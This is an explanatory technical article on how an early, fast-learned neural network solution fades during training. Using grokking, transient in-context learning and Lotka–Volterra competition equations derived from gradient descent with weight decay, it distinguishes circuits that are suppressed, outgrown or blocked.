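# Why a fast-learned neural network solution must be suppressed rather than merely outgrown

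## What it means for an early solution to fade

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Many tasks can be solved well in more than one way. For example, a network that adds numbers can store every sum in its training data, or it can learn a rule that also works for other sums. Researchers sometimes see one solution determine a network's answers early in training and a different solution take over later. They usually say that the early solution fades, but this can refer to several different events inside the network, which need different explanations.

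### Logits, losses and circuits

Suppose a network has to choose one answer from a fixed list. It computes a score for each possible answer, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If o(y) is the logit of answer y, then

p(y) = exp(o(y)) / Σ exp(o(y′)),

where the sum runs over all the answers on the list. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only the differences between logits count. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct answer), averaged over the training examples. It approaches zero as the network becomes confident and right. At finite logits it never gets there, and a larger logit for the correct answer always lowers it a little further.

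Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates how the loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. The push towards a larger logit for the correct answer has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that answer. This push is 0.5 when the network has no preference between two possible answers, and falls to 0.007 once p reaches 99.3%. Many training runs also use weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero. Its common form adds α/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the cross-entropy loss, where α sets the strength of the pull.

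A circuit is the part of a network's weights that carries out one way of solving the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines it more formally as a subgraph of the network's computation, where the nodes are components or the features they represent and the edges are the flow of information between them. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and the final layer computes the logits from that total. A logit can therefore be treated as a sum of contributions from different circuits, though only approximately, because normalisation steps rescale the total. A circuit's strength is the amount it adds to the logit of the answer it supports. Its efficiency, a term from *Explaining grokking through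 circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023), is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm, the overall size of its weights.

Much of the evidence on fading comes from two phenomena, one of which is grokking, or delayed generalisation. The network memorises its training examples early but does badly on held-out test examples. Much later it becomes accurate on those too, with no change in the training data. The fast solution is a memorising circuit and the slow one is a general rule.

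The other is the loss of in-context learning (ICL), which means answering from examples in the input without changing the weights. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses a task that permits both. The input is a series of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a character whose label the network must supply. The network can copy the label from a matching character earlier in the series, or it can recall the label, because each kind of character keeps the same label throughout training. The transformers learned ICL first, and then IWL replaced it. The same pattern appears in a small classification task in *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025). This reverses the direction of grokking, because the network loses the more general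 ability.

### Suppressed, outgrown, blocked

Suppose a network has two circuits, one fast to learn and one slow, that support different answers. Early in training, the fast circuit adds 5 to the logit of its answer and the slow circuit adds 1 to the logit of its own. Later, the slow circuit adds 9 and dominates. The fast circuit could then be in either of two states.

If the fast circuit still contributes 5, the slow circuit has *outgrown* it by becoming stronger while the fast circuit kept its absolute strength. If the fast circuit now contributes 1 because the slow circuit grew, it has been *suppressed*. The cause matters because weight decay or a change in the data could shrink a circuit even without a competing circuit. To establish suppression, an experimenter needs a comparison, such as a run on data that only the fast solution can solve, to see whether the fast circuit keeps its strength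 without competition.

A *blocked* circuit never forms, because its rival has already removed the error it would have learned from. With the fast circuit at 5 and the two answers above, the push on the correct logit is about 0.007, roughly 1/75 of its initial value. A slow circuit that has not started growing by then may stay near zero for the rest of training.

| State | Fast | Slow | Loss when both favour the correct answer | Probability of the fast circuit's answer when they disagree |
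|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 5 | 1 | 0.0025 | 98% |
| Fast circuit outgrown | 5 | 9 | 0.0000008 | 1.8% |
| Fast circuit suppressed | 1 | 9 | 0.000045 | 0.03% |
| Slow circuit blocked | 5 | 0 | 0.0067 | 99.3% |

Varma and colleagues simulated such a pair with two fixed lookup tables. The tables' logits were added together, and gradient descent with weight decay adjusted the strength of each table. When the slow table was more efficient, it began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then replaced the fast one. When it was less efficient, it never grew, and the fast table supplied the answers throughout. The fast table had a head start in both runs, so the head start cannot explain why the outcomes differed.

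### Two mechanisms that do not interact

The effect of speed alone is easiest to see in a pair of mechanisms with nothing in common. Let x be the strength of a mechanism as a fraction of its final value, and let each mechanism minimise a loss of its own, ½(1 − x)². Gradient descent in small steps then gives dx/dt = (1 − x)/τ, where the time constant τ is large for a slow learner. Starting from zero, the solution is

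x(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ).

The slope of this curve is exp(−t/τ)/τ, which is always positive, so neither mechanism ever weakens. With τ = 1 for the fast mechanism and τ = 10 for the slow one, the strengths are 0.63 and 0.10 at t = 1, and 1.00 and 0.95 by t = 30. The fast mechanism's lead is largest at about t = 2.6 and then shrinks only because the slow one catches up. A difference in speed therefore explains why one mechanism appears before the other, but not why the early one would weaken.

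Outgrowing can still help explain a change in behaviour. Suppose the final strengths are 5 for the fast mechanism and 9 for the slow one, instead of 1 and 1, with the same time constants. The slow mechanism overtakes at about t = 8.1 and from then on decides every case on which the two disagree. So if "fade" refers only to the network's answers, the early solution can fade without being suppressed. A link between the circuits is needed if the claim is that the early circuit itself got weaker.

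Real circuits share a network and usually a loss, so the independent pair is an idealisation. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, came close to testing it by measuring generalisation and memorisation speeds on separate datasets. They trained small transformers of many sizes on division modulo a prime number and recorded how many epochs (passes through the training data) each took to reach 99% accuracy on unseen examples. To measure memorisation, they used random labels that carried the same amount of information but followed no rule. Small models generalised faster than they memorised and showed no grokking delay. As the models grew, memorisation time fell more steeply than generalisation time. The size at which the two times crossed correlated with the size at which grokking became consistent, with a systematic offset. Speeds measured separately are therefore a fairly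 good guide to which solution comes first. The measurements don't cover what then happens to the memorised solution, and Song and Ye leave interference between the two processes to future work.

A learner can lose an ability even when it has no rival circuits inside it. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, studied kernel regression, which fits a weighted combination of fixed features and so cannot build circuits. Each input contained L example pairs generated by a hidden vector β of d numbers, called the task, and the learner had to apply the same β to a new point. The training data used only a limited set of tasks. With few training samples, the learner predicted from the average training task μ. With more, it added a correction of about L/(L+d+1) times (β − μ), which brought it near the right answer even for new tasks. With still more,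 it acquired higher-order terms that pulled its predictions towards the nearest training task, and its error on new tasks rose again.

In this account, the useful correction stays in place. It saturates and later terms override it, which is very close to being outgrown. The same holds for the average task. With d = 5 and L = 7, the correction cancels a little over half of μ, but the term that supplied μ has not changed. Turnbull and Simon also trained 12-layer transformers and found that removing certain higher-order statistics from the training tasks delayed memorisation or, in the strongest version, prevented it during the run. That fits their theory, but it does not show that the early components of a transformer keep their strength.

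### Measuring a fading circuit

The natural way to test whether one solution has replaced another is to use a question on which the two give different answers. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses one called the Flip evaluator. The input shows two characters with their usual labels swapped. A network scores 1 if it answers from the context and 0 if it answers from the associations it learned in training.

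Such a score shows little beyond which solution dominates. In the example with logits, accuracy for the fast circuit's answer drops from 100% to 0 whether the fast circuit ends at a strength of 5 or 1. Probabilities are more sensitive than accuracy, but they also depend only on the gap between the logits, so strengths of 5 and 9 give the same 1.8% as strengths of 1 and 5. The training loss falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart either. A sudden drop in the score also doesn't imply a sudden change inside the network. In the independent pair above, accuracy on the conflict test flips at t = 8.1 while both strengths change smoothly, and Barez and colleagues warn that sharp transitions in behaviour can come from gradual changes in many components.

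The word "suppressed" is sometimes used where the behavioural evidence alone would not support it. An appendix to *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses it for an ability that appears and then declines. The basic observation is a falling probability of the correct answer, which is equally compatible with an intact circuit being overridden by a stronger one. The appendix also links the decline to a disruption of the geometry that supported the ability, which is more relevant evidence because it concerns the mechanism itself.

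Measuring a circuit's absolute strength requires looking inside the network. One method is ablation, which means switching off a circuit and seeing what changes. Removing an outgrown circuit of strength 5 hardly affects performance on ordinary examples, because the rival at 9 gives the same answer, so the circuit can look absent when it is merely redundant. Removing the rival is more informative. The fast circuit then gives its answer a probability of 99.3% if its strength is 5 and 73% if its strength is 1. Accuracy would be 100% in both cases, so the experimenter still has to look at the logits. In large networks it is also hard to remove all of a circuit and nothing else. Barez and colleagues say that an identified circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, and they point to redundant pathways as one difficulty.

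Another method isolates each circuit's contribution to the logits. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) could do this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* because their network's general rule used only five frequencies of sine and cosine waves. Restricted loss is the loss when only the rule's components are left in the logits. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting those five frequencies, which measures how well memorisation works alone. In their grokking run, both measures changed while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The method assumes that memorised answers are spread thinly over all frequencies, so that deleting a few has little effect on them. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) applied the same two measures to other mathematical operations in *A Toy Model of Universality*.

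Weight norms offer a further check, but the norm of a whole network combines all its circuits, and a drop may mean only that a more efficient circuit now produces the output. A circuit can also fade in part. After ICL disappeared from the network that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues studied, the second-layer attention heads it had relied on remained almost unchanged, and the later strategy was using them.

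### What two circuits can share

For one circuit's gain to become another's loss, the two must draw on something in common. Varma and colleagues worked with weight norm and named limited capacity and interference between circuits among the other constraints on training. The main candidates for a shared resource are:

- **Remaining error:** the part of the training loss not yet removed, which supplies the gradient to every circuit.
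- **Weight norm:** under weight decay, every circuit's weights add to the same penalty.
- **Width:** all circuits write into a residual stream with a limited number of dimensions.
- **Attention:** a head that looks at one position has less attention left for the others.
- **Share of the output:** where contributions must add up to a fixed total, a larger share for one circuit leaves a smaller share for the rest.

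## Two competing pathways and the Lotka–Volterra equations

The remaining error is the easiest of these resources to analyse. When two pathways in a network add to one output and learn from the same error, their training follows, under simple assumptions, the Lotka–Volterra equations that ecologists use for two species living on one food supply. One can solve these equations almost entirely by hand to find when the early pathway loses strength and when it only keeps the later one from growing.

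### The competition equations

The competitive Lotka–Volterra equations date from the 1920s and carry the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. For two species with population sizes N₁ and N₂, they are

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂].

Here r is the growth rate of a small population without competitors, and K, the carrying capacity, is the size at which the population would level off alone. The interaction coefficient α₁₂ measures how strongly species 2 slows the growth of species 1. In an example from Biology LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation*, α₁₂ = 2 means that each individual of species 2 slows species 1 as much as two individuals of species 1 would.

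The name Lotka–Volterra also refers to a predator–prey model. With x prey and y predators, it is dx/dt = αx − βxy and dy/dt = δxy − γy. The xy terms lower the number of prey and raise the number of predators, so the predators need the prey to survive. The competition equations, in which each species only harms the other, better match a slow circuit that could have formed without the fast one. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo et al., 2024) starts from the predator–prey form and generalises it to many circuits, with interactions of either sign.

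To find the end state, suppose species 2 has settled at K₂ and a few individuals of species 1 arrive. Their growth rate is r₁(1 − α₁₂K₂/K₁), which is positive when K₁ is larger than α₁₂K₂. The same test with the roles swapped asks whether K₂ is larger than α₂₁K₁. Four outcomes are possible:

| Can species 1 grow from near zero? | Can species 2 grow from near zero? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Species 1 excludes species 2 |
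| No | Yes | Species 2 excludes species 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Stable coexistence |
| No | No | The head start decides which one survives |

Neither test includes the growth rates r₁ and r₂. According to lecture slides from West Virginia University, these rates affect the outcome only when it depends on a head start. Biology LibreTexts also warns against the popular shortcut of predicting coexistence whenever each species inhibits itself more than it inhibits the other. This shortcut fails when the carrying capacities differ, but testing whether each species can grow from low numbers still works.

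The Lotka–Volterra equations produce only these four outcomes, but competition in general can have others. Cushing, Levarge and colleagues (2004), in *Some Discrete Competition Models and the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, discuss laboratory experiments with flour beetles in which the starting numbers determined whether the two species coexisted or one died out. The Lotka–Volterra equations never allow both possibilities for the same parameters. They also don't specify the cause of competition, because α records only the effect of one species on another. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* emphasises this limitation. In a neural network, the training rule itself can cause the competition.

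### Deriving the equations from gradient descent

The following is a worked model, with numbers chosen for illustration. Pathway a multiplies two weights u₁ and u₂, and its strength is a = g_a·u₁·u₂. The constant g_a plays the role of the pathway's efficiency. Pathway b has weights v₁ and v₂ and strength b = g_b·v₁·v₂. The network should output a target s, and training minimises

½(s − a − b)² + (λ/2)(u₁² + u₂² + v₁² + v₂²).

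The first term is the squared error and the second is weight decay of strength λ. Write e = s − a − b for the remaining error. If the two weights of a pathway start out equal, they have equal gradients and stay equal, so a = g_a·u² and b = g_b·v². Gradient descent in small steps, with learning rate η_a for pathway a, then gives

du/dt = η_a·u(g_a·e − λ).

The error pushes u up in proportion to the other weight of the pathway, which is also u, and the decay pulls it down in proportion to its own size. The product rule turns this into an equation for the strength of the whole pathway:

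da/dt = 2η_a·a(g_a·e − λ)

db/dt = 2η_b·b(g_b·e − λ).

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) also moves from single layers to whole pathways in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs.

A pathway's growth is proportional to its current strength, as a population's is, because each weight receives its gradient through the other. Substituting e = s − a − b puts the equation for a into Lotka–Volterra form:

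da/dt = r_a·a[1 − (a + b)/K_a], with r_a = 2η_a(g_a·s − λ) and K_a = s − λ/g_a.

Pathway b obeys the same equation with its own constants. Both interaction coefficients equal 1, because a unit of output from either pathway removes the same amount of error. Coexistence and the head-start outcome would then each require K_a > K_b and K_b > K_a at once, which is impossible. The pathway with the larger K therefore excludes the other, unless K_a = K_b.

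Ecology has a general version of this result. Levin proved that, in a large class of models, no more species can coexist stably at equilibrium than there are limiting factors (described in *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*, Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025). The two pathways have one limiting factor, the number e.

The separate learning rates η_a and η_b represent whatever makes an inefficient solution quick to learn. With a common rate η, a pathway's early growth rate would be about 2(η·g·s − η·λ), so the more efficient pathway would also be the faster one, and the less efficient pathway could lead only if it started stronger.

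### Without weight decay, the slow pathway stops growing

Set λ = 0. Both equations then contain the same factor e, and dividing one by the other removes it. The result is

b = b₀(a/a₀)^ρ, where ρ = (η_b·g_b)/(η_a·g_a),

and a₀ and b₀ are the starting strengths. The exponent ρ compares the growth rates of the two pathways. If b is slower, ρ is below 1.

With s = 1, g_a = 0.5, g_b = 1, η_a = 10, η_b = 1 and a₀ = b₀ = 0.001, pathway a learns five times as fast as b, so ρ = 0.2, although b is twice as efficient. By the time the error has gone, a has grown almost a thousandfold and b by a factor of only 1000^0.2, or about 4. The final strengths are 0.996 for a and 0.004 for b. Without a, b would have passed 0.5 at about t = 3.5 and gone on to 1.

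The fast pathway never weakens in this case. The error shrinks towards zero without changing sign, so a and b rise until they level off. Growth in one limits further growth in the other, since together they can only reach s, but it doesn't reduce the other's current value. Sharing the remaining error therefore isn't enough to make the fast pathway fade when both pathways perform exactly the same function.

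The final split also depends on the starting strengths, and a difference in speed has the most effect when the weights start very small. If both pathways begin at 0.3 instead of 0.001, they end at about 0.65 and 0.35, because neither has far to grow.

### Races in larger linear networks

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derived the same kind of competition for a broader family, gated deep linear networks. Each pathway is a chain of matrix multiplications, and gates switch pathways on or off depending on the input, so the network can compute nonlinear functions even though every pathway is linear.

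The equation for each weight matrix adds up contributions from all the paths through it. The contribution of a path p contains an error term,

E(p) = Σ^yx(p) − Σ_j W_j·Σ^x(j, p),

where Σ^yx(p) is the correlation between the path's input and the desired output, W_j is the product of the weights along path j, and Σ^x(j, p) is the correlation between the inputs of paths j and p. The sum over j includes every path that ends at the same output. This corresponds to s − a − b in the two-pathway model, with matrices in place of numbers and with the amount of overlap between two paths depending on their inputs and gates.

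Saxe and colleagues applied the equations to a routing task with M input domains and M output domains, which gives M² possible routes. A network can give each route its own hidden pathway or have groups of routes share pathways. If P routes share a hidden pathway, the hidden layer's learning rate contains the factor P/M² and the outer layers' rate contains √P/M². With M = 10, going from no sharing to full sharing multiplies the hidden layer's rate by 100 and the outer layers' rate by 10. When several arrangements coexist in one network, the one with the most sharing removes the error first and dominates.

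The general solution wins this race. Its shared representation lets the network handle input-output combinations it never saw in training. In tests with MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), Saxe and colleagues found that once training covered roughly 40% of the routes, error on untrained routes was about as low as on trained ones. Networks with large initial weights still fitted their training data but did not generalise in this way. This agrees with the two-pathway model, in which large starting strengths weaken the effect of learning speed.

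The neural race, however, is limited evidence about how a learned solution fades. It explains why a slower pathway stays small once a faster one has removed the error, but its equations contain no weight decay that would later reverse the result. In grokking, the memorising circuit dominates early, but something must then reduce it.

A more direct test of blocking is to handicap one pathway temporarily. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, trained a network with two four-layer pathways and prevented one from learning for part of the training. When the handicap lasted from epoch 0 to epoch 150, the other pathway learned all the features, and the handicapped one did not recover afterward. A handicap of the same length starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect. A handicap in the middle of training changed only the features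 the network had not yet learned. This timing fits the remaining-error explanation, in which both pathways stop changing in response to a feature once the error for it is gone.

### Logits have no fixed total

In the squared-error model, a + b can't usefully exceed s. Classifiers trained with cross-entropy have no such limit. Suppose there are two possible answers and both pathways add to the logit of the correct one, while the other logit stays at zero. The probability of the correct answer is

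p = 1/(1 + exp(−a − b)),

and the push 1 − p replaces e in the equations. Without decay, da/dt = 2η_a·g_a·a(1 − p), and likewise for b. The push is positive at every finite logit, so both pathways keep growing forever. An unregularised sum of logits is therefore not a budget: a larger contribution from a slows the growth of b, but it does not reduce what b contributes.

Dividing the equations still cancels the common push, so b = b₀(a/a₀)^ρ holds here too. With the numbers above, b is about 0.006 when a reaches 10, and 0.01 when a reaches 100. Training slows down enormously, however. Pathway a needs about 250 units of time to reach a logit of 10 and about 2.6 million to reach 20. So b never quite stops growing, but it is blocked for any realistic length of training. *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024) makes the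 same distinction for a small transformer, where two circuits add their logits and compete only because one has already reduced the loss that would train the other.

Cross-entropy can also let a later pathway outgrow an earlier one. If a starts at 0.1, b starts at 0.01, and b grows twice as fast, then ρ = 2 and b = a². Pathway a leads until both reach 1, where the push is still 0.12, so both keep growing. When a reaches 2, b is at 4 and contributes most of the output, although a has never weakened. With squared error and s = 1, the same pair would stop at a = 0.62 and b = 0.38, before b could overtake a.

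### With weight decay, the more efficient pathway wins

With squared error and a positive λ, pathway a grows when g_a·e is above λ and shrinks when g_a·e is below λ. It holds steady at e = λ/g_a, the lowest error at which it can maintain itself. The corresponding level for b is λ/g_b. The pathway with the lower level can keep growing at an error too small to maintain the other. Eventually it reduces the error to its own level, and the other pathway decays to zero.

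The ecologist David Tilman proposed the same rule for species competing for one limiting resource. Each species has a minimum requirement, R*, the resource level at which its growth balances its losses. The species with the lowest R* should exclude the others, however quickly they can grow when the resource is plentiful. *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities* cites a meta-analysis in which about 75% of tests supported Tilman's predictions. In the neural model, the rule follows from the equations and needs no such tests, but trained circuits may not satisfy the model's assumptions.

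The solution for λ = 0 needs only one extra factor:

b = b₀(a/a₀)^ρ · exp[2η_b·λ(g_b/g_a − 1)t].

If b is more efficient than a, the exponent is positive and grows with time. Since b cannot grow without limit, a must eventually fall to zero. The head start and the difference in speed affect b₀, a₀ and ρ, so they can delay the outcome but not change it. If b is less efficient, the exponent is negative and b disappears instead. If the two are equally efficient, the extra factor is 1 and the result is a permanent split, as it was without decay.

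With λ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, pathway a can persist down to an error of 0.2 and pathway b down to 0.1. Their carrying capacities are K_a = 0.8 and K_b = 0.9. Solving the equations gives these values:

| Time | Fast pathway a | Slow pathway b | Remaining error e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.004 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
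| 20 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 24 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 27 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 0.007 | 0.89 | 0.11 |

The fast pathway, a, has nearly reached its maximum by t = 1.5. The remaining error is about 0.2, which is just enough to sustain a but twice the level that sustains b. Pathway b therefore grows by about 20% per unit of time, from a very small base. Between t = 2 and t = 20 it becomes more than thirty times as strong, while the total output and the error barely change. Once b is large enough to lower the error noticeably, a starts to lose more to decay than it gains. The two pathways are equal at about t = 24, and a falls below 0.01 just before t = 32. Eventually b settles at 0.9 and a at zero.

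Pathway a is suppressed in the strict sense, because it falls only when decay is combined with a competitor that lowers the error. If b is removed from the model, a stays at 0.8 indefinitely under the same decay. The early state was only temporary because the slow pathway, b, fits better with smaller weights and so gives a lower value of the full training objective. With a alone at 0.8, the squared error contributes 0.02 to the objective and the weight penalty 0.16. With b alone at 0.9, they contribute 0.005 and 0.09.

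Learning speed doesn't affect which pathway survives, because η_a multiplies both the gain and the loss of a. A pathway that learns quickly also shrinks quickly once the error is too low to sustain it. Near the end, when e is close to 0.1, the fast pathway shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time. If η_a were 5 instead of 10, the decay rate would be half as large.

The strength of decay mainly determines when the takeover happens. With λ = 0.01, the pathways become equal at about t = 250, roughly ten times as late as with λ = 0.1. As λ approaches zero, the takeover time grows without limit, which is why the result with no decay looks so different. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, however, pathway a cannot grow even at the start, and b is the only solution that appears.

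With decay, the same pathway wins under cross-entropy, because 1 − p replaces e. At λ = 0.1, pathway a alone would settle at p = 0.8, a logit of 1.39, and pathway b would then grow until p reached 0.9, a logit of 2.20. Decay therefore limits the sum of the logits, which is unbounded without it. Varma and colleagues' theorem about decay and circuit efficiency, which concerns modular addition, extends the idea beyond pathways made of two weights.

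### Pathways that overlap only in part

Both pathways so far could do the whole job. Real solutions often agree on some examples and differ on others. To represent this, let the output be a vector and let each pathway contribute along its own direction, with c the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If the target has a component of 1 along each, the equation for a becomes

da/dt = 2η_a·a[g_a(1 − a − c·b) − λ],

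and b has the matching equation. The interaction coefficients are now c instead of 1. At c = 0 the pathways are independent, and at c = 1 they compete for a single error as before.

When c = 0.5 and there is no weight decay, the fast pathway first rises to almost 1 and removes nearly all the error along its own direction. Half of the error along the other direction remains, so b keeps growing. This growth also adds to the output along a's direction, which then overshoots the target, so the gradient pushes a back down. Both a and b end at 2/3. The fast pathway loses a third of its strength without any decay, much as a regression coefficient falls when a correlated variable is added. The remaining error alone can cause partial suppression, provided that the slow pathway also reduces error that the fast one cannot.

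With λ = 0.1 and the earlier efficiencies, the pathways settle at a = 0.47 and b = 0.67. They coexist because each can grow from near zero while the other is at its capacity. The fast pathway is still partly suppressed, since it settles well below the 0.8 it would have kept without the other pathway.

Kleinman and colleagues trained a network in which they handicapped pathway B for the first 200 epochs and permanently removed pathway A's ability to learn one feature. After the handicap ended, B learned that feature and no others. B could evidently still learn after its late start, but a lack of error on the other features stopped it from learning them.

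Ecologists see a similar difference between species that need exactly the same thing and species that don't. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* cites an experiment by Hansen and Hubbell in which two bacteria with similar requirements for one nutrient coexisted neutrally, with nothing to favour any particular balance between them. This resembles the permanent split between equally efficient pathways. The two phytoplankton species studied in the paper also had nearly equal phosphorus requirements, but they converged to the same mixture from very different starting numbers. The paper attributes this to their use of different parts of the light spectrum, which gave each species a resource of its own.

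### What the two-pathway model leaves out

The model gives each pathway its own weights, but circuits in a trained network often share parts. A gradient that strengthens a shared part can help both circuits, so they need not be purely competitive. In the gated networks of Saxe and colleagues, a hidden matrix learns faster because many pathways run through it. Describing such a case would require positive as well as negative interaction terms.

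Training on small random batches also adds noise. Without decay, every split with a + b = s fits equally well when the pathways do the same job, so the loss would not correct a random shift of strength from one to the other. With decay, the winner in the example stays the same, but small disturbances can change the timing considerably. Starting b at 0.01 instead of 0.001 makes the takeover happen about 11 time units earlier, which shortens the wait by almost half.

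Adaptive optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, which changes the growth law. In a crude approximation, each weight moves at a constant speed in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weak pathway no longer grows in proportion to its strength. With λ = 0, the same starting values, and speeds of 10 and 1 for the weights of a and b, the slow pathway ends at about 0.028 instead of 0.004. It still contributes little, but blocking is less severe.

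A head start matters more in deeper pathways. Consider two equally fast pathways without decay that start at strengths of 0.002 and 0.001. If each has two weights, they keep the ratio of 2 to 1 throughout training. If each has four, they end at about 0.99 and 0.01. With three or more weights per pathway, the head start can again decide the outcome even when there is decay. The push on each weight then contains the product of at least two other weights, so near zero it is weaker than the decay. For a pathway of three equal weights with g = 1 and λ = 0.1, a rival that holds the error at 0.2 prevents growth from any strength below 0.125. A more efficient solution could therefore remain blocked permanently, which cannot happen with two weights per pathway.

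The assumption of very small training steps also matters. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, studied parallel pathways with squared error and no weight decay. With small steps, one pathway dominated and the others were near zero, as expected. With larger steps, the dominant pathway grew first and then weakened as the others grew. The reason is sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at a solution. Gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is below 2 divided by the step size; otherwise the error oscillates instead of shrinking.

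For pathways with L layers and strengths σ_h, Kim and Lee derived a sharpness of L·Σσ_h^(2 − 2/L). With two pathways of 20 layers and a target of 1, the sharpness is 20 if one pathway produces the whole output and about 10.7 if they share it equally. Training steps between 0.1 and about 0.19 are therefore too large for the one-pathway solution but not for the equal split, and the resulting oscillations transfer strength between the pathways until the network reaches a stable split. Kim and Lee saw the same transfer in a small nonlinear network with three layers per pathway. With two layers, the formula gives the same sharpness for every split, so the effect is absent from the hand-solved model. When the pathways have different depths, the shallower one learns faster and still has the largest share of the output in the flattest solution, but not all of it. Large enough training steps can thus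 weaken a fast pathway even when both pathways do the same job and weight decay is zero.

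## Competition for the remaining error in a one-layer transformer

The two pathways of the hand-solved model had the same form and differed only in speed, efficiency and starting strength. In a transformer, the circuits that compete to reduce the same error can be built quite differently. In work from 2024, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, Nguyen and Reddy analysed one such network, in which attention performs in-context learning (ICL) and a separate part memorises. They use the same few equations to explain why ICL sometimes never forms and sometimes forms and then fades.

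### The task and the network

Before training, Nguyen and Reddy generate K items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and randomly assign each one a label of +1 or −1. An input consists of N = 100 of these items with their labels, followed by a target item without a label. The target is always a copy of one of the 100 labeled items in the context.

The network can therefore copy the match's label from the context (ICL) or store all K labels in its weights (IWL). The test for ICL uses items that never occurred in training. The test for IWL uses training items but leaves the target out of the context, so only a stored label can help.

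The network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer multilayer perceptron (MLP). With few items, it memorises and never acquires ICL, while with many it acquires ICL and memorises little. The switch is sharp, at about K = 10,000. Near that point, some random seeds produce ICL and others memorisation, but few produce a mixture. When ICL appears, accuracy stays at chance for a long time and then jumps to almost 100%. If training continues for much longer, with stronger weight decay on attention than on the MLP, ICL gradually disappears.

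Nguyen and Reddy argue that the switch happens because the MLP takes too long to memorize the labels, not because it lacks the capacity to.

### A model that adds two logits

To analyse the competition, they built a minimal model that keeps the MLP but reduces the attention layer to two trainable numbers, β and w. The first sets how strongly attention favours context items that resemble the target. The second multiplies the label that attention retrieves. The attention logit is

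z_ATT = w · Σ_j A_j·ℓ_j, with A_j = exp(β x_j·x_target) / Σ_k exp(β x_k·x_target),

where ℓ_j is the label of context item x_j. The MLP receives only the target and computes a logit z_MLP from it. The model adds the two, so the probability of the label +1 is 1/(1 + exp(−z_ATT − z_MLP)).

For high-dimensional random vectors, the product x_j·x_target is about 1 for the matching item and about 0 for the others. The matching item then receives e^β/(e^β + N − 1) of the attention. With N = 100, this is 1% at β = 0, 60% at β = 5 and over 99% at β = 10. ICL needs a large β to find the match and a large w to pass its label to the output.

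The model assumes that attention and the MLP work independently and add their logits, as the two pathways did under cross-entropy. It also assumes that β and w capture everything important about how the attention layer learns. Nguyen and Reddy stress that they did not derive the model from the full transformer, so the case for it depends on whether its predictions hold for the full transformer.

### How in-context learning starts

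Let φ be the logit that the MLP adds to the correct label of a training item. While w and β are small, the loss is approximately

⟨log(1 + e^(−φ))⟩ − (c₁/N)(e^β·w − c₂·w²/2),

where the angle brackets mean an average over the K items. The first term is the loss the MLP would have alone. The second is the reduction due to attention. Gradient descent on it gives

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N)·w·e^β.

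The factor c₁ is the average probability that the MLP assigns to the wrong label, or equivalently the push 1 − p averaged over the items. It starts at 1/2 and approaches zero as the MLP memorises. The factor c₂ rises from 1/2 towards 1 and only restrains w.

At the start, attention spreads evenly over the context, and the retrieved value is the average of 100 labels. One of these is the target's own label, so the average leans very slightly towards the right answer and gives w a push of size c₁/N. β begins to grow only when w is positive, because locating the match is useless until its label affects the output. From then on, w and β speed up each other's growth.

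Suppose the MLP learns nothing, so that c₁ and c₂ stay at 1/2. Starting from w = β = 0, a numerical solution of the two equations gives:

| Time | w | β | Attention on the matching example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 1.1% |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.9% |
| 260 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 6% |

At about t = 275 the solution shoots off to infinity. In the network, growth slows once attention on the match nears 100%, but the long plateau and sudden jump are the same. Nguyen and Reddy's approximate formula for the time of the jump is

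t_ICL ≈ N·√(2π)·e^(−β₀),

where β₀ is the starting value of β. For β₀ = 0 it gives 251, a little too early because it leaves out the c₂w term. These time units are proportional to training steps, with an unknown constant.

During the plateau, attention reduces the loss by only about 1/N, so it has almost no effect on how fast the MLP learns. But the MLP already affects attention through c₁.

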